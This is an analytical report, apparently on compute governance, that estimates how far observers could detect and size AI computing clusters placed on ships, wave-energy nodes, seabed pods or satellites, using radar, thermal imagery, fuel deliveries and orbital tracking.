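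A vessel that stopped broadcasting its position would be one of many. Paolo and colleagues detected about 30,000 untracked vessels at any given time and estimated that 63 to 77 per cent were fishing, which leaves roughly 7,000 to 11,000 others. Whether a particular vessel was untracked is a statistical judgement, because broadcasts and radar images rarely coincide in time. The researchers estimated where each broadcasting ship was when the image was taken, then scored possible matches by position, the chance that radar would detect a ship of that size, and whether the lengths agreed. They accepted enough matches to reach 17 million, the number of broadcasting ships that should have appeared in the images. This is a reasonable way to estimate the share of silent ships worldwide, but any one unmatched detection could still be a ship that was broadcasting normally.

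Their software for separating fishing vessels from other vessels would not recognise a computing ship either. Apart from a vessel's estimated length, it relies on the surroundings, such as water depth, temperature and distance from port, so it learns where fishing boats tend to be rather than what they look like. An observer would need a sharp image taken at the right moment to identify the converted ship, or would need to know about the conversion already.

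### A scattered fleet of small nodes

Supplying 50 MW would take about 100 of Mocean's planned units, 250 of Panthalassa's planned 200 kW units or nearly 1,700 vessels like Ocean-3. KNKX's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) describes Panthalassa's nodes as white orbs, larger than a sailboat, that float hundreds of miles from shore with most of the structure below the surface. Mocean's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that its units sit so close to the water that they "would basically be invisible" from land.

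The visible part of an Ocean-3 is at most about 8 metres across, smaller than one pixel in a Sentinel-1 or Sentinel-2 image. Paolo and colleagues say their method misses most vessels under 15 metres. They also note that an object smaller than a pixel can still appear if it reflects strongly, as metal does. No one has published a measurement of how often Sentinel-1 would detect one of these nodes, so any figure is an assumption.

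Suppose that the satellite has a 1 per cent chance of detecting each node on a pass, that 250 nodes are spread over an area 500 km on each side, and that the satellite images all of it. The chance of detecting at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

On average, though, the image would show only two or three nodes among many other spots. In quiet waters far from shore, Paolo and colleagues found 5.4 detections per 10,000 square kilometres that matched no broadcast, which they treat as an upper limit on false alarms. That rate would produce up to 135 spots over this area. If each node had a 10 per cent chance of being detected, the image would show about 25 nodes, and an analyst might start to notice an unusual concentration. Placing the nodes close together would shrink the area to search, but the software detects objects within 1 km of each other less reliably, because neighbours raise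 the average brightness against which it compares each pixel.

An observer who already knew a node's location could examine it with a sharp optical image, in which the orb would be about 25 pixels wide. Using such images to search the whole area once would cost almost 4 million dollars, at 15 dollars per square kilometre. Some of that money would be wasted on images of cloud, and the nodes would keep drifting.

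Even a clear picture might not show what a node was for. Panthalassa's founders wanted to use wave energy to make clean fuels and run computers, and their first prototype produced hydrogen. A hydrogen node and a computing node might look the same from above. Communications traffic over the satellite link that a computing node needs is a better clue.

### Facilities on the seabed

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and visible light reaches only a short way down in muddy coastal water such as that off Shanghai. An observer would therefore have to look for the equipment around a submerged data centre rather than the centre itself.

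Some of that equipment may be above the water. According to The Star's *China trials 'energy-saving' underwater data centres* (2025), an elevator connects the main pod of the Shanghai design to a segment above the surface for maintenance access. The centre lies between two phases of a wind farm, surrounded by more than 50 turbines. When Paolo and colleagues adjusted their software for crowded areas, it found every object in the wind farms they tested, where small weather masts often stand between the turbines. A radar search would therefore probably detect a steel segment there, but an analyst would have little reason to take it for anything but a mast or a substation.

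A seabed centre drawing megawatts also needs a cable, unless it carries its own generator. The Shanghai centre gets its electricity from the wind farm through cables that also carry data. Microsoft's Project Natick, an experiment off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, used a cable to shore for a single pod of about 860 servers. Ships lay cables slowly along a predictable line, so an observer might notice a cable that ended where no structure was visible. Another cable would attract much less attention in a wind farm, where cables already run between the turbines.

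Installing the pods takes surface ships too. MERICS's *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers* includes a drone photograph from February 2025 of a computing cluster being lowered into the sea off Hainan, in southern China. *Data hubs advance digital economy* (Wang and Chen, 2025) reports that the developer plans 100 pods there. The Shanghai project began with a 2.3 MW demonstration. If later modules were of a similar size, HiCloud's planned 500 MW centre would need more than 200, and a crane ship would have to lower them one after another. Radar satellites would very probably detect a crane ship that worked at the same place for months.

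The pods may need few visits once they are in place. A crew may have to raise a whole sealed module to replace one failed computer, but only six of Natick's servers failed in more than two years. Paolo and colleagues measured traffic around offshore structures by counting ships that stopped within 200 metres of one for at least two hours. Analysts could apply the same test to patches of sea with no visible structure, though the researchers counted only ships that were broadcasting their positions. They counted about 792,500 hours of these stops around wind turbines in 2021, and visits to a pod in a wind farm would be hard to distinguish from turbine maintenance.

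Sound might help where radar cannot. During the Cold War the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed, and a data centre is easier to listen for in one respect, because it doesn't move. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, which would be 100 hertz in China. Pumps might add noise, but accounts of the Chinese designs differ. A HiCloud representative quoted by Antena 3 describes a refrigerant that rises as gas and returns by gravity without electric power, while MERICS describes seawater being pumped through radiators. Nobody appears to have published a recording of an underwater data centre or an attempt to detect one by sound. The Shanghai centre would be hard to hear over the wind turbines around it and the heavy shipping nearby.

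A foreign ship could lawfully survey the seabed with sonar on the high seas, but not around the Shanghai centre, which lies well inside China's territorial sea. That zone extends 12 nautical miles, or 22 km, from the coast. Sonar would show the shape of a recently installed pod fairly well, but marine growth might make an older one less distinct. Natick's pod came up covered in algae, barnacles and sea anemones.

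### Before the facility goes to sea

A hull or pod is usually visible on land or at a quay long before it starts computing. Shipyards are large and stay in place, so an observer can photograph them repeatedly. On 11 September 2025, an AFP photographer recorded workers finishing the Shanghai pod, a large yellow capsule, on a wharf at Nantong. The centre began full operation eight months later. Keppel's construction schedule leaves about two years for such observation. A conversion might be harder to spot, because the ship already exists and the yard may do much of the work inside the hull.

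The best place to count Panthalassa's nodes may be the factory the company unveiled in Vancouver, Washington, in November 2026. Panthalassa plans to send finished nodes down the Columbia River to the ocean. Workers assemble the nodes indoors, but a steel tube 52 metres long is easy to see on a river barge. A 50 MW fleet of 200 kW units would mean 250 departures. Counting departures would set an upper limit on the number of nodes at sea from that factory, but would not show which ones held chips. It would also miss nodes from the factories the company hopes to open elsewhere.

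Written records can provide information that a photograph of a hull does not. The classification society ABS is checking Samsung Heavy's 50 MW design against its own rules and those of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. A merchant ship also has an entry in a national registry and an identification number that stays with the hull when its name or flag changes. A state could use that number to link a converted ship to its earlier use as a tanker or cargo vessel. These records are not national technical means, and a government building a facility for its own use might not need a private classification society.

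Even with complete records, it could still be hard to identify who is using a facility. Samsung Heavy proposes that shipowners buy the floating data centres and lease out their capacity on long contracts, much as they charter out tankers. A registry might then list a Greek shipping company as the owner, while the name of the company using the chips appeared only in a private contract.

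## Could heat and power supply reveal the size of a cluster at sea?

An observer who suspects that a barge holds computers must still estimate how many. A barge cooled by seawater has no rows of fans to count, but it needs a source of electricity and releases most of the resulting heat into the sea.

A barge that uses 50 MW in total, including its pumps, could run about 20,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if its PUE were 1.1. Atomarine, a start-up that wants to moor data centres offshore, estimates in *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* that its planned platforms would have a PUE of about 1.1. That is below the 1.2 to 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes on land, but it comes from a model, and Atomarine has yet to build a platform. An error in the power estimate would change the chip count by the same proportion.

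### How much water would the barge warm?

It takes about 4.1 megajoules to warm a cubic metre of seawater by 1°C. If the barge returns its cooling water to the sea 10°C warmer than it took it in, it has to pump

50 MW ÷ (4.1 MJ × 10) ≈ 1.2 cubic metres a second.

This flow is small compared with those of coastal power stations. A typical 1,000 MW Chinese nuclear unit discharges about 41 cubic metres of water a second at 9°C above the intake temperature, according to *Quantifying Thermal Discharges from Nuclear Power Plants* (2025).

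A thermal satellite records the temperature of only the very top of the water, so the size of the trace depends on how the heat spreads. One limiting case is that all of it escapes through the surface. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, give the rate at which warm water loses heat as 20 to 40 watts per square metre for each degree above its natural temperature. At 40 watts, the barge would keep

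50 MW ÷ 40 W ≈ 1.25 square kilometres

of sea 1°C warmer than its surroundings. At 20 watts the area would be twice as large.

At the other extreme, the heat mixes into the passing sea. A current of 0.1 metres a second through a section 500 metres wide and 10 metres deep carries 500 cubic metres of water past the barge every second. The same 50 MW, spread through all of that water, warms it by about 0.02°C.

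Landsat, the US government's series of Earth-observation satellites, would probably detect the first of these traces and miss the second. Its current thermal images have a resolution of about 100 metres, so an area of 1.25 square kilometres would fill 125 pixels. The older Landsat satellites that Zhang and von Hippel assessed could distinguish temperature differences of 0.5 to 1°C, and ASTER, an instrument launched in 1999, could distinguish 0.2°C. The well-mixed plume would differ from the surrounding water by only about 0.02°C. Newer sensors can detect smaller differences than ASTER could, but the sea's natural temperature variations would still hide the plume.

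A real plume would fall between these cases. Warm water is slightly lighter than cold and tends to float, so the plume might form a layer 1 metre thick and 100 metres wide. Drifting at 0.1 metres a second, that layer would be about 1.2°C warmer than the sea around it. A stripe 12 metres wide and 10°C warmer would look much the same in a Landsat image, because Landsat averages the temperature across each pixel. Thermal pixels are large because thermal radiation has a wavelength about 20 times that of visible light, so a telescope needs an aperture 20 times wider to produce an equally sharp image. SatVu's first satellite, whose pixels were 3.5 metres across, could have resolved the narrow stripe.

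### What satellites have measured at power stations

Nobody seems to have published thermal measurements of a floating data centre, but power stations have discharged warm water into the sea for decades. *Remote sensing of power station thermal discharges* recounts how Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board used thermal sensors on aircraft from the mid-1960s. *Application of Landsat Thematic Mapper data for coastal thermal plume analysis* compares a Landsat image taken on 18 June 1986 with temperatures measured in the Pacific beside California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

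One of the longest records comes from the Haiyang nuclear plant on China's Yellow Sea coast. *Quantifying Thermal Discharges* uses 139 good Landsat images from 2013 to 2024, about one a month. Before the plant started, the water at its outlet and its intake differed by about half a degree at most. Afterwards the outlet was warmer by an average of 4.6°C in September and 7.3°C in January. If the water leaves the plant 9°C warmer, as is typical, the satellite understated the rise by between a fifth and a half, probably because the discharge had already mixed with some cooler seawater.

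The researchers also mapped the water that was at least 1°C warmer than a reference patch about 3 km from the intake. It covered 19.3 square kilometres in winter and 33.4 in summer. If Haiyang's two reactors each discharge at least 1.5 GW of heat, as is typical for a 1,000 MW unit, a 50 MW barge would release at most a sixtieth as much as the two together. If the warm area shrinks in proportion, the barge's would cover at most about 0.3 square kilometres in winter and 0.6 in summer. It would probably be smaller on any one day, because the researchers combined the highest temperatures from a whole season's images.

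An area of 0.3 square kilometres is still 30 Landsat pixels. *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) used ten pixels as a rough minimum for recognising an operating uranium plant by its warm roof. A barge 200 metres long and 50 metres wide covers only one pixel, so Landsat would have to detect the water rather than the vessel.

The sea's temperature also varies naturally, sometimes by more than the barge would change it. Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Analysis on temperature field in the coastal area*, found natural differences of up to about 2.5°C within 2 km of a nuclear plant in Fujian, China, before it began operating. The site of the future outlet was already 1.0 to 1.5°C warmer than that of the intake. After the plant started, the outlet was at most 3.0°C warmer than the surrounding water, and a plume of 1.2°C could easily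 have gone unnoticed there. Repeated images would help because a plume, unlike a natural warm patch, would start at the barge every time. But Landsat images a given place only about every eight days, and Jiang and Wang, who work for a nuclear power company, concluded that it could hardly track a discharge through a whole tidal cycle.

The size of the warm area depends a good deal on the tide. *Temporal and Spatial Characteristics of Thermal Discharge of Xiangshan Harbor* (2025) covers two coal-fired stations on a narrow bay in eastern China. The warm area there was larger on the ebb tide than on the flood, and larger at neap tides, when currents are weak, than at spring tides. At Haiyang, the flood tide confined the plume to a small bay and the ebb carried it out past the headland. An analyst who inferred power from the warm area alone would get different answers on different days, even if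 the station ran steadily.

Thermal readings can also be wrong by several degrees. The Multispectral Thermal Imager, a US Department of Energy satellite with 20-metre thermal pixels, observed the Pilgrim nuclear plant on the Massachusetts coast while buoys measured the water temperature. *Assessment of MTI Water Temperature Thermal Discharge Retrievals with Ground Truth* (Pendergast and Kurzeja, 2002) compared 16 of the satellite's images with the buoy readings and found a typical error of 3.5°C, or 2.8°C against the average of three buoys. Part of that error came from the buoys, whose thermometers were 30 cm below the surface. On a sunny day, the paper's formula makes the surface more than 3°C warmer than the water at that depth when the wind is 1 metre a second, but only about 0.1°C warmer at 5 metres a second. Temperature differences within one image are more reliable than absolute temperatures,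 and an image taken at night avoids most of the sunlight effect.

### A heat source smaller than the barge

North Korea's main reactor at Yongbyon is rated at 5 MW of electricity. If it converts between a fifth and a third of its heat to electricity, it discards 10 to 20 MW, less than half as much as the barge. *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon* (2021), by Beyond Parallel, a Washington think tank's Korea project, used ASTER and Landsat satellite images from that autumn and found water up to 4°C warmer where the cooling channel met the river.

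A longer series gave less consistent results. Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* examined 29 sets of Landsat images taken between January 2022 and March 2024. While a reactor was operating, the images showed strong heat patterns in eight months, weak patterns in seven others, and no pattern on at least one date. They showed no strong pattern while the reactors were shut down. A strong pattern is therefore fairly good evidence that something is running, but the absence of one is poor evidence that nothing is. Some of the strong patterns came from the reactor buildings rather than the river, so the results for warm water alone are weaker.

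Landsat's images also did not show whether the warm water came from that reactor or from a second one next to it. SatVu's sharper images separated the two outflows, and its *Use case* describes warm water at one on 23 November 2023 and at both on 6 December. A satellite of that kind should also be able to detect a barge's cooling outlet, where the water is hottest, on a clear day. This would help show that the barge was operating, even if the size of the plume remained uncertain.

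Yongbyon's river is narrow, however, and many of the measurements come from lakes, rivers and bays, where heated water lingers. Conditions for barges in a harbour would be fairly similar. On the open sea, waves and currents would mix the heat downwards more quickly, and the plume would change direction with the wind. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* shows the Pilgrim plume heading straight out to sea in one image and along the coast in another. But the temperature of the open ocean is much more uniform than that of coastal water, as Pendergast and Kurzeja found when they compared Pilgrim with a site in the tropical Pacific, so a faint plume might be easier to pick out there if it stayed near the surface.

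The arms control researchers Zhang and von Hippel calculated that a large enough river could in theory dilute several gigawatts of heat until ASTER could not detect it. They thought many rivers carried enough water to do this for a 30 MW reactor. A 50 MW barge produces heat on a similar scale, and the open sea can provide far more water than most rivers.

### From a warm patch back to megawatts

Detecting a plume is easier than measuring how much heat is in it. The Multispectral Thermal Imager Project's *Thermal Discharge at Power Plants* quotes Jack Hills of Los Alamos National Laboratory on the two possible methods. If analysts know the flow and temperature of the water before it mixes, they can calculate the plant's output directly. Otherwise they have to add up the extra warmth across the whole surface layer, whose thickness depends on the wind. A satellite can measure the temperature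 at the barge's outlet, but not the flow or the depth of the warm layer.

An analyst could estimate the heat output by multiplying the area of each patch of the plume by its temperature rise and by the rate of heat loss. That rate can range from 20 to 40 watts per square metre per degree, so the estimate would be uncertain by a factor of two even if an image recorded the whole plume's surface temperature perfectly. The estimate would also omit any heat still in the water or too faint to register. If the warm layer were 1 metre thick, a sensor that recorded only differences above 0.5°C would miss about 40 per cent of the heat. The visible part of the plume would also take about a day to drift past, by which time the tide would have turned.

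Lakes allow better estimates. Scientists at the Savannah River National Laboratory can predict a power station's output from the warm water it releases into a cooling lake by simulating the currents in a lake whose shores they know, according to the Rochester Institute of Technology news article *Remote Technology Sees Through Ice, Snow and Hot Air*. *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery* (Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues, 2007) describes laboratory experiments in which the heat leaving a water surface rose in step with the unevenness of its temperature, for total losses of 400 to 1,800 watts per square metre. Water 1°C warmer than the surrounding sea loses only 20 to 40 watts per square metre more than water at the sea's temperature, so it is doubtful that the method would work on the barge's plume.

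On the high seas, a state could send a ship to tow thermometers across the plume without boarding the barge. The crew could measure the plume's depth, width and speed, which a satellite cannot do, and calculate the heat. Inside another country's territorial sea, the crew would need permission.

### Counting the gas

Samsung Heavy's 50 MW design can generate its own electricity in solid oxide fuel cells, which turn liquefied natural gas into electricity without burning it, as Tom's Hardware describes. If the cells convert half of the gas's energy, the barge needs 100 MW of gas. A kilogram of gas holds about 50 megajoules, which gives

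100 MW × 86,400 seconds ÷ 50 MJ ≈ 170 tonnes a day.

This is about 380 cubic metres of liquid a day. A small tanker carrying 7,500 cubic metres would have to come about every 20 days. Radar satellites could detect the tanker, and ship registries list its capacity. But if each visit lasted half a day, a satellite passing every six days would detect only about one visit in twelve. The tanker's own position broadcasts would be a better record, as long as its crew left the transmitter on.

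An observer would have to estimate the electricity supply from the gas deliveries. A full cargo every 20 days supplies about 98 MW of gas, which produces 39 MW of electricity at 40 per cent efficiency and 59 MW at 60 per cent. This range is narrower than the one from a thermal image, but it assumes that the tanker unloaded its whole cargo at the facility. The observer could check this by seeing whether the tanker floated higher in the water when it left.

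Fuel deliveries might also be too infrequent for an observer to estimate a cluster's size from them. Atomarine plans to put its gas turbines on a separate vessel moored alongside the computing barges, and it illustrates this with a picture of a large liquefied gas carrier. Such ships typically hold about 170,000 cubic metres. If a power vessel kept tanks of that size, one filling would run a 50 MW barge for more than a year, so an observer who watched for six months might see no tanker.

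Burning the gas leaves other traces that satellites might detect. Couture, Alvara and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, trained software to estimate power stations' emissions from the vapour plumes visible in satellite images. This method would work less well at sea if the generator, like the chips, were cooled with seawater and had no cooling tower. Thermal images could at least show whether a power vessel was running. ISS Tracker's *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia* reported that one of the first HotSat-2 images, which SatVu released in May 2026, showed reduced operation at a large Indian refinery.

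### Other sources of power

Some sources of power would leave much less to count than gas, although a few would make the heat easier to find:

| Source of 50 MW | What an observer could count | Heat involved |
|---|---|---|
| Liquefied gas, 50% efficient | A 7,500 m³ tanker about every 20 days | 100 MW, part of it in exhaust |
| Wind, 45% average output | Eight 15 MW turbines | 50 MW |
| Waves, 200 kW a unit | 250 floating units | 0.2 MW at each unit |
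| Ocean thermal, 3.75% efficient | One large ship | About 1,300 MW taken from surface water |
| Nuclear, 33% efficient | A reactor vessel, with no regular fuel deliveries | 150 MW |
| Cable from shore | A substation on land | 50 MW |

Wind turbines are easy to find and count, and rotor size gives a rough estimate of their rated power. Eight turbines of 15 MW, running at 45 per cent of capacity on average, would supply 54 MW. They would supply far less on a calm day, so the barge would need batteries, a backup generator or a cable to the grid. If it had a cable, the number of turbines would be a poor measure of its computing. Even if the 50-odd turbines around the underwater data centre off Shanghai were only 4 MW each, they would average about 90 MW at the same rate, nearly four times the centre's planned capacity.

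With wave power the count is more informative, because each of Panthalassa's nodes carries its own generator and chips. Multiplying the number of nodes by 200 kW would give a reasonable upper limit on the cluster's power, if an observer could find them. Their heat would not help with the search, because one node could warm at most about 10,000 square metres of sea surface by 1°C, the area of a single Landsat thermal pixel.

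Ocean thermal plants run on the temperature difference between warm surface water and cold water from hundreds of metres down. The warm water boils a fluid such as ammonia, the vapour drives a turbine, and the cold water condenses it again. New Atlas' *Floating data center would provide water and electricity to 32,000 homes* describes a proposed ship, the Kraaken, that would be powered this way, and cites a modelling study that put the efficiency of a 100 MW plant at 3.75 per cent. At that efficiency, generating 50 MW of electricity would require about 1,300 MW of heat from the surface water.

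The chips' heat would barely warm that flow. An American government estimate, also cited by New Atlas, is that a conventional 100 MW plant would move 38 to 76 billion litres of seawater a day. Half of that is 220 to 440 cubic metres a second, so the chips would warm the water by about 0.05°C or less. The water would probably also leave the ship cooler than the surface water and sink. An observer looking for a warm plume from the Kraaken, which exists only as a design, might find a cool patch instead, or nothing.

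A reactor could run for years without fuel deliveries, so tracking them, the best method for a gas-powered barge, would not work. A barge with a reactor would also put three times as much heat into the sea as one powered by cable. A plant with an efficiency of 33 per cent discards 100 MW to generate 50 MW, and the chips then turn the 50 MW into heat as well. The warm patch could cover three times the area. An analyst who thought the power came by cable would attribute all the heat to the chips and overestimate the computing by a factor of three.

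A cluster powered from shore would give an observer the least to measure at sea. The observer would have to look for the substation where the cable starts. The capacity of its transformers would set an upper limit on the cluster's power supply, as in the FAS analyst's estimate for Colossus, but the substation might also serve a port or a town.

### Power that does not go to the chips

These estimates measure energy, which a vessel can use for things other than computing. The Kraaken would send 40 MW of its 100 MW ashore and keep 60 MW for its data centre, so an observer who assumed that all 100 MW ran chips would overestimate the computing by two-thirds. The developers also want the ship to produce 30 million litres of fresh water a day. New Atlas points out that the exported and computing power already add up to 100 MW, leaving nothing for desalination or the ship's own pumps, and that the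 developers have not published a detailed power balance. Even with the developers' published figures, an observer might struggle to work out how much power the chips would get.

A seabed cable looks the same whether it carries power to a ship or to shore. Heat could in principle distinguish the two cases, because electricity sent ashore releases its heat elsewhere. A ship that exported power would therefore warm the sea less than expected from its generators' output. So would a ship that made hydrogen, because part of the energy would leave in the fuel. Desalination and bitcoin mining turn nearly all their electricity into heat on board, so a ship doing either could match a data centre of the same size in both power supply and heat.

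Idle chips cause the opposite error, an underestimate, because fuel use and heat follow the actual load, which on land averages 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. If deliveries suggested that a barge was using between 39 and 59 MW, its full capacity could be anywhere from 49 to 98 MW. The range would be wider still if the operator had not yet installed all the chips. The generators could also supply more power than the computers need, because operators like to have a spare.

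### Combining two traces

The power supply sets an upper limit on a cluster's size, since some of the power may go elsewhere, and the heat visible in the water gives roughly a lower limit, since some heat will have escaped unnoticed. For a barge fed by eight turbines, the upper limit is about 54 MW on average. If a thermal image also showed 1 square kilometre of sea 1°C warmer than its surroundings, the barge would be releasing at least 20 MW, assuming the lowest rate of heat loss, 20 watts per square metre per degree. The image would narrow the range to 20 to 54 MW, whereas without it an observer could not rule out that nearly all the power was going ashore. The lower limit would be unreliable if the warmth came from another source or if a generator on board added its own heat.

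If two traces each give an estimate that is probably within a factor of two, and their errors are unrelated, combining them reduces the factor to

2^(1/√2) ≈ 1.6.

A second estimate helps little if it is much less accurate than the first. Combining one that is good to a factor of 1.4 with one that is good to a factor of 2 gives a result good to about a factor of 1.35. This calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. Tanker visits and exhaust plumes both depend on how much power the generators produce, so both would lead to an overestimate of the computing if the ship exported power.

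Tracking tanker visits and the warm patch for months would probably be more useful than averaging them once. If the tankers came less often and the patch shrank, the chips were probably idle. If the tankers kept coming but the patch shrank, some of the power might be going elsewhere. The observer would have to compare measurements from similar tides and seasons, because Haiyang's patch was 1.7 times larger in summer than in winter.

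Bernstein judged that thermal images were not robust enough to verify an enrichment plant's status on their own, though they could trigger an inspection or reduce the number of inspections needed. The plant he studied typically drew about 1,000 MW, according to Zhang and von Hippel, which is some 20 times as much as the barge.

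## Could a computing satellite be told apart from other satellites?

An observer looking for a computing cluster in orbit has an advantage over one searching the sea, because governments and companies already track most objects larger than about 10 cm in low orbit (below about 2,000 km). They can usually say which rocket launched an object, but they often know much less about what a particular satellite does.

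### What is in orbit and what companies plan

The computing satellites launched so far are small. Starcloud, a start-up, launched Starcloud-1 in November 2025. Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026) describes it as a 60 kg satellite the size of a small refrigerator, with five Nvidia chips, one of them an H100. Starcloud planned to launch a successor in October 2026, but there seems to be no public report of a launch.

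China's Three-Body constellation has 12 working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). Google launched its first test satellite for Project Suncatcher, a research effort, on 1 October 2026. The satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips, which can run for about 15 minutes before needing to cool down, according to Scripps News. Google has since booked a much larger rocket (Jewett, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, 2026).

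The planned constellations are much larger. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million computing satellites under the name Starmind. SpaceX must have the first one working by November 2033 and the last by November 2040, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026). Marcy's *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists applications from Starcloud for up to 88,000 satellites and from Blue Origin for 51,600. Mathur's *Data centres in space?* reported that the FCC was still reviewing other companies' proposals when it approved SpaceX's.

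In December 2026 Nvidia presented Kyber Galaxy, a computer it designed with SpaceX for these satellites. It has 72 Rubin chips and weighs about half a tonne, and the companies plan to launch it in 2027, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026). Mediasat also cites a financial analyst's forecast that SpaceX could have 5 GW of computing in orbit by 2028. That would take more than 40,000 satellites of SpaceX's 120 kW AI1 design, well over twice the number of satellites now working in all orbits. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks orbital data centres are unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030.

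### From launch to catalogue

The United States operates early-warning satellites with infrared sensors that detect a rocket's hot exhaust. The satellites show when and where the rocket took off and which direction it is heading. This is nearly enough to work out the plane of its orbit.

Launch time is also a clue. Satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit get almost constant sunlight. To reach that orbit, a rocket has to launch at roughly six in the morning or evening, local solar time, because the launch site passes under the orbit's plane only at those times. Google's test satellite launched from California at 11:32 in the morning, so it almost certainly flies in a different orbit and spends part of each lap in the Earth's shadow. But a dawn-dusk launch doesn't prove that a satellite is used for computing, since Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites also use a dawn-dusk orbit.

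Once the rocket has released its payload, ground radars pick it up. They get its distance from the time an echo takes to return (4 milliseconds at 600 km) and its speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on the way up and again on the way back. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, 36,000 km up, is 60 times as far away as one at 600 km, so its echo is

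60⁴ ≈ 13 million

times weaker. Trackers therefore rely mainly on telescopes for the high orbits.

Telescopes can also follow satellites in low orbit, but only when the satellite is in sunlight and the sky behind it is dark. Marcy, an astronomer, works out how long a dawn-dusk satellite at 500 km stays in view after sunset. The angle at the Earth's centre between the observer and a satellite on the horizon is

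arccos(6,371 ÷ 6,871) ≈ 22°,

and the Earth turns 15° an hour, so the satellites take about 90 minutes to sink from overhead to the horizon. They are visible for as long again before sunrise.

Six numbers describe an orbit and the satellite's position along it. Software adjusts them until the predicted positions match the measured ones, then predicts when the satellite will next come into view. If the satellite appears early or late, either drag from the thin air at that height differed from what was expected or the satellite fired its thrusters.

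The US Space Force keeps the main public catalogue. It numbers an object only if it can establish who owns it and which launch it came from, according to a rule quoted in Akarinohon's *Satellite catalog*. That is easy when a rocket carries one satellite. Google's satellite shared its rocket with 129 other payloads, and after such a launch radars detect a string of objects in nearly the same orbit. *TakeMe2Space sets course for orbital data centre, plans six satellites* (Jacob, 2026) reported that one of the other payloads was to be a satellite from the Indian company TakeMe2Space, which planned for a transfer vehicle to release it up to a week later.

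Trackers identify the satellites in such a crowd partly by asking their operators. The Space Force sometimes lacks the information to name an object, in which case the website Orbital Focus takes the name from public sources. An operator that disclosed nothing could keep its satellite unnamed for some time, though trackers would still know its orbit.

A launch also reveals little about who will use a satellite. Google has bought launches from both SpaceX and Blue Origin, which are preparing their own computing satellites. Starcloud's chief executive compares the company to Equinix, which rents out space in its data centres, so a foreign government that identified a Starcloud satellite might still not know whose work it was doing.

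### What the catalogues leave out

At the beginning of November 2026, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) put the number of tracked objects in orbit at about 47,360. About 19,610 of these were satellites, of which 15,800 still worked. The other objects were mostly debris and spent rocket stages. The catalogue of tracked objects ran out of five-digit numbers on 11 July, according to CelesTrak, a website that distributes orbital data.

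A computing satellite would be large enough to appear in these lists. Radars and telescopes routinely track objects down to about 10 cm in low orbit and to between 30 cm and a metre in geosynchronous orbit. Even Starcloud-1, which is the size of a small refrigerator, is several times larger than the low-orbit limit. ESA estimates from a statistical model that more than 50,000 objects exceed 10 cm, MENews247 reported, so trackers miss some, but those are probably fragments.

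Catalogues also have gaps unrelated to object size. ESA (2025) has a separate category for tracked objects that nobody has identified. According to Planet4589's *GCAT* (2026), compiled by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, the Space Force keeps additional lists for its analysts, and objects on them may have no match in the main catalogue. The public American catalogue also omits the orbits of the country's classified satellites. Amateur observers work out many of these orbits with binoculars, cameras and stopwatches.

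Marcy writes that many satellites remain uncatalogued because armed forces launch and operate them in secret. The paper, which is mainly about light pollution, gives no count or source. Early-warning satellites detect rockets, so a launch would be hard to hide. It seems more likely that the larger powers know about nearly every satellite and don't share all of what they know. A state without its own radars would depend on what they share. In June 2026 the United States gave Britain and Australia read-only access to its civilian space traffic system, according to Exterra JSC's *Orbital Data Centers, Golden Dome OTAs and a European Space Act Update*.

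Tracking can also fail after a satellite is in the catalogue, particularly if it changes orbit often. The Space Review's *Space sensemaking and space domain understanding*, by the telescope company ExoAnalytic, describes automated tracking in four steps, from measuring a satellite's position in an image to detecting a manoeuvre. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, the whole chain works 96 per cent of the time, but if each is 90 per cent reliable, that falls to 66 per cent. ExoAnalytic claims the higher figure for geosynchronous orbit, which it watches with more than 400 telescopes, and considers the data on low orbit insufficient. It sells such data, so it has a reason to think so, but the companies do plan to put their computing satellites in low orbit.

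States also register satellites with the United Nations under a convention from the 1970s, and the registration includes each satellite's "general function". A few vague words are enough to meet that requirement, and some governments register satellites late or not at all.

### Identifying a satellite that is only a point of light

From the ground, an ordinary telescope sees most satellites as moving dots, but a dot can be measured. Its brightness gives a rough idea of size. Marcy scales from SpaceX's Starlink V2 Mini, a communications satellite with about 105 square metres of solar panels. It appears at magnitude 6 to 7.5, on a scale where lower numbers are brighter and the naked eye reaches about 6. Starcloud-3, a planned satellite of 200 kW, would need about 600 square metres of panels on Marcy's assumptions. At the bright end of the range, its magnitude would be

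6 − 2.5 × log₁₀(600 ÷ 105) ≈ 4.1,

which people could see without a telescope. Marcy's own example is a 5 GW array 4 km across, which would be brighter than Venus, but the companies' applications to the FCC are for large numbers of much smaller satellites.

The scaling depends on the new satellites reflecting light as Starlinks do, and SpaceX has worked to darken Starlinks. BlueWalker 3, a test communications satellite with a 64 square metre antenna, has reached magnitude 0.4, brighter than nearly every star. A bright satellite is therefore probably large, but it could just as well be used for communications as for computing.

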